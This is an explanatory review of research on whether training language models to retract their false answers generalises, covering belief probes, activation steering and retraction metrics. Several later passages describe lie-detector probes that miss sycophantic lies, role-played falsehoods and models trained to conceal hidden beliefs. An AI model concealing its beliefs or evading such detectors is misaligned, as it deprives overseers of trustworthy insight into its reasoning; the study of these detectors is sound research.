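# Whether fine-tuning language models to retract false facts generalises beyond the training questions

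## What it means for a model to retract a false fact

A large language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it sometimes gives a false answer even though it can state the relevant facts correctly. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to name a politician born in New York City and answers "Hillary Clinton". When asked separately where Clinton was born, the same model answers Chicago. The model could retract its first answer by adding, after the name, that Clinton does not fit the request, but it seldom does. Yang and Jia report that further training can make it retract much more often, including on new questions of the same kind as those in the training data. It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond those questions, partly because "beyond" can mean two different things.

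### Retraction and its neighbours

Yang and Jia use the word *retraction* for a model's immediate acknowledgement that the answer it has just generated is wrong or does not fully meet the request. Nobody prompts for it, and the model need not go on to supply the right answer. The wording can be oblique. Yang and Jia use a second language model as a judge of what counts, and one of the worked examples in its instructions concerns a request for a football manager born in Sydney. The response names Guus Hiddink, "born in Melbourne, Australia (near Sydney, Australia)", and that counts as a retraction. (Hiddink is Dutch and was born in neither city, so a retraction can even be right for a false reason.)

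The definition matters most where the answer contradicts the model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what the model can state correctly when asked directly, without help from the prompt. If the model did not know where Clinton was born, it would fail to retract her name out of ignorance, and training it to be candid would not give it the missing fact.

Self-correction on request is different. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) study the usual version, in which the model answers and a second prompt then tells it to revisit the question and its answer and produce a revised response. The model can infer from the second prompt that something may be wrong, so it has had help if it then finds an error. On two of their benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge, the second pass turned correct answers into wrong ones in up to 13.25% of the test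 set. In the word game Codenames, one model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so its revisions don't show that it had found errors.

Retracting a false claim is also different from correcting it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a system that flags doubtful claims in a model's output and then has the model choose to maintain, retract or correct each one. They train separate graders for retractions and corrections, because a good correction must also replace the false claim with a true one. Neither is the same as answering correctly the first time. A model that retracts every false answer could still start by answering "Hillary Clinton" every time, so better retraction is no evidence that the model makes fewer errors.

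### Changing a model and looking inside it

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model further on example inputs paired with the outputs the trainers want. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, to make those outputs more probable. To teach retraction, trainers can use a question and an answer to it as the input, and a verdict on that answer as the wanted output.

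Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers use a method that needs fewer. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to a weight matrix *W*. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold only 65,536, but training these can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

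While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called *hidden activations*, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so it computes 32 lists of 4,096 numbers for the last token of "Hillary Clinton". A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. To make a *belief probe*, researchers collect activations that follow answers known to be correct or incorrect, and fit the weights so that the score separates the two groups.

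The score measures the model's *momentary belief*, which is shorthand for whether its internal state just after giving an answer resembles its state after true answers or after false ones. This belief can disagree with the model's parametric knowledge. For example, the state after "Hillary Clinton" may resemble the state after a true answer, even though the model answers "Chicago" to the direct question.

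As Prasad and colleagues explain, a probe that predicts well across contexts is evidence that the activations contain some information. To claim that the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see the behaviour change, which they can do by *steering*. They subtract the average activation following incorrect answers from the average following correct answers to get a *steering vector*, *v*. While the model runs, they replace an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards "correct" and a negative α towards "incorrect".

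### Scoring retractions

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, then retracts 27 of the wrong answers and 3 of the right ones. Its *retraction recall*, the share of wrong answers it retracts, is 27%. Its *retraction precision*, the share of its retractions that concern wrong answers, is 27 out of 30, or 90%. Its *false retraction rate*, the share of right answers it retracts, is 3%.

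High recall alone doesn't show that a model retracts only its wrong answers, since a model that retracts everything scores 100%. Such a model usually has low precision (here it would be 50%), but only if the test contains enough right answers. With 100 wrong answers and 10 right ones, retracting everything gives 91% precision.

Probe scores are graded, so they need another measure. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends it as a measure that requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

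### Two meanings of "generalise"

Teaching a model to retract false facts could mean teaching it a habit of checking what it has just written and taking it back when it is wrong. This would not require changing any stored fact. In the Clinton example, the model already has Chicago available and only needs to learn to infer from it that its answer does not fit. The habit generalises if it appears on questions that were not in the training.

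The same phrase could also mean removing one particular false fact. Suppose a model does say that Hillary Clinton was born in New York whenever someone asks. *Knowledge editing* changes what a model says about a chosen fact, either by altering selected weights or by fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes another method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treat the chosen claim as true, and the target model trains on them. Here, generalising means that the model should answer Chicago however the question is worded, name Illinois as the state of her birth, and still say that her husband was born in Arkansas.

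Editing one fact implies updates to related facts, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls ripple effects. Testing a model on rephrased questions does not measure these effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) lists separate benchmarks, one with human-written paraphrases of each question and another built to evaluate ripple effects. A broader notion, *belief depth*, is the extent to which an implanted fact appears in related tasks, survives challenge and has the same kind of internal representation as genuine knowledge.

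The habit of retracting answers is separate from a change in the facts a model has stored. A model might retract well on every topic without any change to its stored facts, or it might learn a changed birthplace for Clinton, and everything that follows from it, without ever retracting an answer.

### A ladder of distance

A *held-out question* is one that the training did not use. It can be a weak test, because it may differ from the training questions only in the names. A held-out question is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source and template as the training questions, and *out-of-distribution* if it differs from them in topic, format or task. The examples below range from in-distribution questions to ones that differ considerably from the training questions. Most of them come from Yang and Jia.

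| Distance from the training | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| The training item itself | "Hillary Clinton" as a politician born in New York City | Nothing |
| A held-out item of the same template | A writer born in Oran, Algeria | The profession, the city and the answer |
| Another dataset | A child of Joe Jackson | The relation: parentage in place of birthplace and profession |
| Another task | A sum about a download that has to restart from the beginning, which the model treats as 60% unfinished | The error is a step in the middle of a calculation |
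| A fact implied by the corrected one | The state in which Clinton was born | The question concerns a consequence, and there may be no answer to retract |

The implied fact is in the last row of the table, but it differs from the other rows more in what it tests than in its distance from the training questions. It tests whether a belief has changed and spread, while the other rows test the habit of retracting.

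Training a model to correct errors can carry over to a new topic but transfer poorly to errors from a different source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on worked examples of error and correction reduced failures to correct errors in mathematics, even though over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to fix errors planted in chains of reasoning. The skill degraded significantly on errors that the models made themselves, even where the planted errors covered the natural ones well.

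Success on held-out questions of the same template is not enough to show that a model has retracted a false fact, because the model could be following a different rule that gives the same answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Going by shape, going by position and counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the original test, and no number of new pictures with the same layout could have distinguished between these rules.

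*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a fine-tuned language model can score almost perfectly on held-out examples and worse than chance on another kind of text. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a German news text came from a human or an AI, then tested it on four sets of texts. He scored it with *d′*, a measure of how well answers separate two groups, on which 0 is chance and negative values mean that the answers tend to be reversed. The model reached 4.28 on held-out news, 2.18 on segments from a local newspaper, 1.39 on textbook summaries and −0.58 on short chat messages. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, those figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.999, 0.94, 0.84 and 0.34. The model did badly on the chats because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat in the same way. The study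 covers only one model and one kind of judgment, which is not retraction, but it shows that even a very high held-out score does not guarantee good performance on tests further from the training data.

### Rival explanations of a better score

If a fine-tuned model retracts more of its wrong answers, the most interesting explanation is that its momentary belief has changed. In that case, the model retracts "Hillary Clinton" because training has made its state after that answer resemble the state after a false answer rather than a true one. A belief probe fitted to the original model should then separate right answers from wrong ones better after training than before. But better output doesn't imply that the belief has changed. Laubrock also tested whether models could judge negated statements true or false. In the base version of one model, Apertus, a probe correctly classified every statement,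 while the model's own answers tended to be the reverse of the truth (*d′* of −0.88). Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers to the maximum score by changing how the model used information it already had.

Alternatively, the model may have learned a cue peculiar to the training data, as the network did with the positions of the stars. Yang and Jia's examples may contain such a cue. All their wrong answers came from the model's own output, but the model produced too few right ones, so they added names from the answer key. A fine-tuned model could therefore score quite well by distinguishing names it would have produced itself from names it would not. Perhaps no model does this, but testing on new questions from the same source cannot show whether one does. Switching from birthplaces to celebrities' children cannot show this either, because both datasets had right answers added in the same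 way.

Or the model may simply have become readier to say "wrong". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence that the observer demands before responding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show how a single score blurs them. On a benchmark of when to call a software tool, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. The standard formulas are

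*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For retraction, *H* is the recall and *F* the false retraction rate.

The model in the scoring example, with a recall of 27% and a false retraction rate of 3%, has a *d′* of about 1.27. Suppose that training raises its recall to 74% and its false retraction rate to 27%. Its *d′* is then 1.26, almost unchanged, even though recall has nearly tripled and precision is still a respectable 73%. The model is no better at telling false claims from true ones, and only its criterion has moved, from 1.25 to about zero.

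Dong and colleagues found that steering moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, whereas supervised training on correct labels moved the criterion and raised sensitivity. Fine-tuning for retraction also uses correct labels, so it will probably do both, and a rise in recall is hard to interpret without the false retraction rate. A rise in *d′* shows that the model has not merely become more willing to say "wrong", but it can still come from a learned cue, as the *d′* of 4.28 on held-out news did. Distinguishing a learned cue from a changed belief requires questions on which the cue no longer works.

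## How retraction is tested and what a belief probe predicts

A fair test of retraction must exclude errors that a model makes from ignorance. Yang and Jia therefore built a separate test set for each model, containing wrong answers that the model had given but contradicted in a different conversation.

### Collecting errors that a model can recognise

Yang and Jia started from two sets of questions that language models often get wrong. WIKIDATA questions ask for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, and a model can easily name a politician from the wrong city. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced questions of this form in 2024 but did not release them, so Yang and Jia made new ones by pairing popular professions with cities and keeping the pairs that have at least one correct answer.

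CELEBRITY questions give a parent and ask for a child. Berglund and colleagues found that models answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" more easily than "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", although both questions concern the same fact, and called this the reversal curse. The reversal curse makes these questions suitable for testing retraction, because a model may name the wrong person as Pfeiffer's child and still know who that person's parents are. Berglund's team asked each question ten times and counted a success if the expected child came up at least once. But a parent may have several famous children, so a different name isn't necessarily wrong. Yang and Jia's version therefore lists all the children of each parent.

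To turn the questions into test items, they sampled answers from the model with some randomness. They then asked the same model *verification questions* about each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and "What is Hillary Clinton's profession?". They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted the original request, and a right answer only if the model got all the verification questions right. They put each question and its chosen answer back into the model's context, as if the model had just written the name, and let it continue. It might end the sentence, add some biography, or remark that Clinton was born in Chicago. They call the result a *continuation dataset*.

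Because of the filter, the retraction rates apply only to errors that the model can recognise. The rate over all its errors is probably lower, since the model is unlikely to retract an error it can't recognise. The filter also requires only that the verification replies be inconsistent with the answer, not that they be true, so a name like Guus Hiddink's could stay in the set because the model gave a false birthplace.

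Llama 3.1 8B has 1,202 test items from WIKIDATA and 826 from CELEBRITY, with right and wrong answers in about equal numbers. Qwen2.5 7B (from Alibaba) and OLMo 2 7B (from the Allen Institute for AI) correctly name few of the children, so their CELEBRITY sets contain 1,000 wrong answers each but only 142 and 209 right ones, respectively. Every answer is a single short name. Yang and Jia mention longer answers, such as a list of 15 politicians born in New York City, as an untested extension.

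### Deciding what counts as a retraction

Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, judges each continuation. It is instructed to look for an explicit statement, after the initial answer, that the answer does not fully satisfy the question. Signs can include a word such as "but" or a detail that conflicts with the request. The judge is also instructed to ignore its own knowledge of whether the answer is right, and to write a short analysis before outputting "True" or "False". The instructions include four worked examples for each dataset.

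To check the judge, Yang and Jia labelled 40 random continuations from each dataset by hand. The judge agreed with them on 39 from WIKIDATA and 38 from CELEBRITY. With samples this small, an error rate above 10% is still possible, so they also ran a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, on 3,606 continuations from WIKIDATA and 2,478 from CELEBRITY. The two judges agreed on 97.5% and 97.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

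κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave out its labels at random in the same proportions. A κ of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The values here were 0.94 for both datasets. Two thirds of the continuations came from steered models, which retracted either most of their answers or almost none, and that probably made them easier to judge than ordinary output.

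Even when judges agree, they may be counting the wrong thing. On the WIKIDATA training questions, 18% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B retracted were phrased like "Hillary Clinton's friend", where the model turns the name into a possessive so that the answer refers to somebody else. Only 1% of the answers it did not retract were phrased this way. Yang and Jia accept that such phrasing is awkward but can technically count as retraction, though it can hardly be called an admission of error.

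### How often untrained models retract

Before further training, the models rarely retracted their wrong answers. The last column of the table is calculated from Yang and Jia's other figures and the sizes of the test sets, assuming that all the sets are evenly split except Qwen's and OLMo's on CELEBRITY.

| Model | Dataset | Retraction recall | Retraction precision | False retraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
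| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 25.8% | 90.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 11.2% | 88.2% | 1.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WIKIDATA | 13.2% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | WIKIDATA | 53.0% | 91.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 14.8% | 77.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 2.9% | 96.7% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | CELEBRITY | 1.5% | 88.2% | 1.0% |

On WIKIDATA, about nine in ten retractions were of wrong answers, so the models had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones but rarely acted on it. Qwen and OLMo have similarly high precision on CELEBRITY, but this is weaker evidence of that ability. In OLMo's test set, 83% of the answers are wrong, so retracting at random would give a precision of 83%. OLMo retracted 15 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 2 of the 209 right ones, which is hardly evidence that it could tell them apart.

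The larger Llama model retracted twice as often as the smaller one. It was better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers (*d′* of about 1.71, against 1.26 for the smaller model) and had a lower threshold for retracting (criterion of 0.78, against 1.28). The comparison is rough because each model has its own test set.

The wording of the question affects recall as much as the size of the model does. The smaller Llama model's recall on WIKIDATA was 26% with "Name an association football player who was born in Naples, Italy". When Yang and Jia rephrased the questions to begin "Can you name", recall rose to 46%. With "Which association football player was born in Naples, Italy? Just name one", it fell to 6%, perhaps because asking for just one name makes the model more likely to stop.

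They also tried putting an irrelevant false statement before each question, namely that Barack Obama is a politician who was born in New York City. Recall rose to 47%, but the precision they report implies that the false retraction rate also rose, from 2.8% to about 11%. This leaves *d′* slightly lower than before, at 1.17, so the model retracted more often but was no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

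One reason for low recall is that a model may end its answer before it can retract. Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after the name in 74% of the WIKIDATA examples. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, recall rose to 57%. The false retraction rate also rose, to about 12%, and *d′* barely changed (1.35). On CELEBRITY, adding "is" made no real difference to recall. Early stopping also can't explain the other models' low recall, since Qwen stopped after the name in only 0.3% of the WIKIDATA examples and retracted less than half as often as Llama. A recall figure such as 26% therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a change in wording alone can double it.

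None of these rates apply to *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yang and Jia excluded these models because they often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" but also go through alternative answers unnecessarily. It would be hard to tell a retraction from routine second-guessing in such a model.

### What the belief probe predicts

Yang and Jia used a belief probe to decide between two explanations for why a model fails to retract an error it can recognise. The model might momentarily believe the error is correct, or its internal state might register the error without this affecting what it writes.

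They trained one probe per layer on the activations just after the answer, using questions and answers that had nothing to do with retraction. These came from Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TriviaQA (questions from quiz websites) and SciQ (school science questions), with 800 examples from each. Half the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the incorrect ones. They then applied the probes to WIKIDATA and CELEBRITY without refitting them.

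The probes had to be tested on other datasets because a good fit to the training data would prove nothing. Each probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights but only 2,400 training examples, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can generally fit any labels, even random ones.

Yang and Jia used AUROC to measure how well the belief scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and retracted answers from those the model kept. For retraction, they reversed the score, since low belief should go with retraction. The probes predicted retraction much better than they predicted correctness, and their predictive power emerged in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in Qwen and OLMo on WIKIDATA. On CELEBRITY, those two models retracted too few answers for the AUROC to mean much.

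Some overlap between the two results is inevitable, because most retractions concern wrong answers. Based on the figures for Llama 3.1 8B on WIKIDATA, a probe that tracked only truth, and tracked it perfectly, would have an AUROC of 1 for correctness and about 0.73 for retraction. A probe that perfectly tracked retraction would have AUROCs of about 0.61 for correctness and 1 for retraction. The actual probe's results are closer to the second pattern, even though its training data contained no retractions. This is why Yang and Jia think the score measures the model's own momentary judgement of its answer. On their reading, the model keeps a wrong answer because its internal state represents the answer as correct.

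The result holds less well in the 70B model. To limit overfitting, Yang and Jia expanded the training data for this model's probes to 8,000 examples, adding datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, paraphrase and the topics of news articles. In layers 29 to 35 (of 80), the probes predicted retraction moderately well, and still better than they predicted correctness, but not as well as in the smaller models. Yang and Jia suggest that larger models may mix more features in each layer. A probe trained to detect correct answers on everything from trivia to news topics may also be a less precise measure of belief about facts.

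### Uncertainty as a rival predictor

Perhaps the model retracts answers it is unsure of, and the belief score reflects this uncertainty. Yang and Jia tested three measures of uncertainty for Llama 3.1 8B on WIKIDATA.

*Token-level entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens while it produces the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, it is

−(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log *p*ₜ(*v*),

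where *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*. It is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token each time, and grows as more tokens become plausible. As a predictor of retraction, it had an AUROC of 0.518.

*Consistency-based uncertainty* is the fraction of five sampled answers to a question that differ from the answer being tested. If two of the five are "Hillary Clinton", that answer's uncertainty is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The AUROC was 0.533. *Inter-answer entropy* measures how varied the same five answers are, regardless of which answer is being tested. Its AUROC was 0.505. All three measures are close to chance, and the belief probe did much better.

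That is good evidence that these measures do not explain retraction, but they are poor measures of doubt for this type of question. Many politicians were born in New York City, so a model that was certain about fifty of them could still give five different names and score as highly uncertain. Token-level entropy has the same defect, because many first names could begin a correct answer. A fairer comparison would use the model's confidence that Clinton in particular was born in New York, such as the probability it gives to "yes" when asked directly. Yang and Jia acknowledge that uncertainty may need a more precise definition before anyone can rule out a connection with retraction.

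### Whether the probe simply transfers badly

The case for "belief" depends partly on the probes not separating right answers from wrong ones very well on the new datasets. One explanation is that the model internally represents many of its errors as true. Another is that a probe fitted to trivia and science answers stops working on other material, in which case its low score for correctness would reflect a flaw in the probe and not be evidence about the model.

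Probes do often fail in this way on answers that models write themselves. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. The statements were generated from templates on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and some of the false ones were absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion"). On topics left out of the training, the network's average accuracy was 0.83 at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. A network trained on the original statements still reached 0.74 when the false statements were replaced with ones that the model found more plausible.

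Accuracy was much lower on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions, averaging between 0.56 and 0.59 depending on the layer, even though this time the training data were answers of the same type. The test was hard because Servedio and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right about half the time. The model may not know these facts well, so there may be little for a probe to find. Still, a probe can do well on artificial statements and perform close to chance on real output.

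Yang and Jia suggest that such failures may occur because the probe tracks what the model believes at that moment, in which case it should misclassify the errors that the model believes. Their explanation is supported by the fact that the probe predicts retraction, which a probe that had merely stopped working would not do.

But another of their experiments complicates the claim that the model's internal state represents its errors as true. For a practical application, they trained a separate probe on the model's own right and wrong answers, and it classified such answers with an accuracy of 0.819 on Llama 3.1 8B. So the activations contain a good deal of information about whether these answers are correct, which the belief probe doesn't detect. This is close to the possibility they wanted to rule out, that the model represents the error internally but doesn't express it in its output. Alternatively,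 if the correctness probe's training data included names added from the answer key, the probe may only have been detecting those names.

More recent research on whether truth probes transfer gives mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on several datasets, including Natural Questions. Most pairs of probes were nearly orthogonal, and transfer succeeded only where their directions were aligned. However, "nearly orthogonal" meant a cosine similarity below 0.5, which is a loose definition. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap.

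*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found in one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The type of training data seems to matter more than whether it comes from the same source as the test.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user wants to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset. So a general direction can exist even if a probe trained on one narrow dataset misses it. This supports Yang and Jia's choice of three different question sets, all with short answers in a format similar to WIKIDATA's.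 Format matters because a change of style alone reduced probes for a 27-billion-parameter model to chance in work by Kumar (2026), cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026).

### Whether the probe measures belief or something else

A probe for truth can transfer well and still measure something else. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) recounts this objection from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who reproduced two earlier probing methods and found that the probes did not generalise to negated sentences, even when the training data included them. If a probe for truth rates "Paris is in France" high, it should rate "Paris is not in France" low. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that truth is hard to isolate from features that correlate with it in the training data, such as how widely people believe a statement.

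The problem with negation now seems limited to some layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements at every layer. Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified other statements of this kind almost perfectly but got negated ones almost entirely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negation, and these are also the layers where Yang and Jia's probes start to predict retraction.

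Probes can get negated sentences backwards for reasons unrelated to belief. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared truth probes with classifiers that see only the wording of the statements. One such classifier, trained on statements about which country a city is in, memorised pairs of cities and countries. When "not" was inserted into the statements, its score fell to 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, because the memorised pairs now had the opposite label. On most truth datasets, the wording-only classifiers scored close to chance, which is reassuring for truth probes in general. Yang and Jia don't make this comparison. It would be useful because GPT-4-turbo wrote all the incorrect answers in their training data and may have left stylistic traces.

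The worry that the probe detects features that accompany truth is harder to dismiss. Hillary Clinton was a senator for New York, so her name and the state appear together in many texts. A high belief score after her name may mean that the model in some sense takes her to have been born there, or it may only reflect the strong association. Both explanations would predict that the model keeps her as its answer. Separating them would require comparing wrong answers that are closely associated with the place with wrong answers that are not, matched for how firmly the model gives the true birthplace when asked.

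Schouten and colleagues found that belief probes also respond to irrelevant context. They gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", and measured how far the premise moved the probe's score for the hypothesis. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated one or random characters. For many probes trained on hypotheses without premises, the irrelevant text moved the score about as far as the relevant premise did. Training with premises helped, but on Llama 2 7B irrelevant text still had roughly 40% to 80% of the effect of a relevant premise.

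That would be a serious fault in a measure of settled belief, but it is less clearly one in a measure of *momentary* belief, because irrelevant context also affects retraction, as the false statement about Obama showed. If that statement also lowered the belief scores by enough to match the change in retraction, the probe would be tracking a real instability in the model. Yang and Jia measured retraction with that prompt but did not report the probe's scores, so it is unknown whether this happened.

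Schouten and colleagues also compared a version of OLMo 7B that had undergone instruction tuning (training to follow requests) with one that had not. In its later layers, the tuned version was more likely to treat whatever the context asserted as true, even against its own assessment. This might explain why models don't retract their errors. If the same applies to a model's own words, writing "Hillary Clinton" in reply to a request for a New York-born politician could by itself raise the belief score. All the models in the retraction experiments were instruction-tuned, but Schouten and colleagues tested statements in the prompt, not answers the model had generated.

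It is also unclear whether a probe measures the model's own belief or that of a character it is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose views contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods, and many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. WIKIDATA has no such characters, but the result suggests that a probe's score can depend on the role a model has taken on, and a helpful assistant that has just given an answer is also in a role.

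The objection most relevant to retraction is that Yang and Jia read the activations just after the answer, in the same state from which the model computes its next token. That token may be a full stop or the start of an objection. After an incorrect trivia answer, a model may be slightly more likely to continue with "but" or "however" than after a correct one, and a probe trained on such states could learn to detect that difference. It would then predict retraction very well and correctness only moderately, as the belief probe does, without measuring any judgement about Clinton's birthplace. *The Truth Was Never Gone* mentions a 2026 study that, for a related reason, left out the last few tokens of each response to prevent its probe from inferring the truth from the output.

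Testing a belief probe properly requires models whose beliefs are known independently of their answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models by training reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, which he verified in their chains of thought. Two activation probes that did well on models prompted to lie did much worse on these. A judge that read the chain of thought remained accurate (0.82, averaged over true and false cases), although Cooney notes that his verification method favoured it. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. This does not refute Yang and Jia's reading, because Cooney's models were concealing something, whereas a model that does not retract the answer "Hillary Clinton" presumably is not. But it does mean that, for now, "belief" is a name for a direction in the activations that predicts retraction.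 Steering can test whether that direction also influences retraction, but not whether it represents a judgement about the answer or just an inclination to object, since either would influence retraction.

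## Changing retraction by steering the model's belief

Yang and Jia tested whether the belief direction influences retraction by steering the model along it and counting how often the model then retracted its answer.

### Building and applying the steering vector

They built a separate steering vector for each layer ℓ from the same trivia and science answers on which they had trained the belief probe:

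*v*_ℓ = mean(*h*_ℓ after correct answers) − mean(*h*_ℓ after incorrect answers).

This is a *difference-in-means* vector. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as the average difference between two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. When every prompt has both responses, the two definitions give the same vector, because it doesn't matter whether you average before or after subtracting.

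Yang and Jia replaced each activation *h*_ℓ with *h*_ℓ − α*v*_ℓ in *negative belief steering* and with *h*_ℓ + α*v*_ℓ in *positive belief steering*. They did this only at the last token of the answer. In the Clinton example, they would change the activations at the end of "Hillary Clinton" but not those for the question or for anything after the name.

They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 6 to 14 with a strength α of 1.2, Qwen2.5 7B at layers 10 to 18 with a strength of 2.5, and OLMo 2 7B at layers 8 to 30 with a strength of 1.5. These strengths are large, because an α of 1 moves the state by the whole average gap between correct and incorrect answers. At each of nine consecutive layers, steering moves Llama's state by 1.2 times that gap. Each layer adds its output to what it receives, so the shifts accumulate. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, the state that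 leaves layer 14 may have moved by several times the average gap.

Yang and Jia chose these settings by hand, using ten extra wrong answers from WIKIDATA to look for the fewest layers and the lowest strength that produced retractions in natural language. When steered well, Llama rejects Giannina Braschi as an example of a poet born in Panama City, saying that she was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico. When they steered layers 0 to 30, Llama put "nor" after every name, as in "Giannina Braschi nor Omar Cabezas". Doubling the steering strength for OLMo to 3.0 made it follow the name with "Nope" or "notwithstanding". Other kinds of steering have a similarly limited useful range. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which steers with individual features extracted from a model's activations, reports little effect at low strengths and incoherent text at high ones.

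All ten tuning examples were wrong answers, so a setting that made the model retract everything would have looked as good as one that made it retract only its errors.

### Effects on the three models

Steering changed retraction a great deal in both directions.

| Model | Dataset | Recall, unsteered | Recall, negative steering | Recall, positive steering | Precision, negative steering | Precision, positive steering |
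|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | WIKIDATA | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 52.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% | 48.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% | 85.5% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | CELEBRITY | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0% | 82.2% | No retractions |

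The perfect precision under positive steering means little because it is based on only a few retractions (four for Llama on WIKIDATA and probably one for OLMo).

Steering had similar effects when Yang and Jia changed how the model generated text or how they worded the question. The figures in the table come from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable token. When they sampled tokens with some randomness instead, Llama's recall on WIKIDATA was 31% without steering, 90% with negative steering and 4% with positive steering. Negative steering also raised retraction, and positive steering suppressed it, for every wording they tried.

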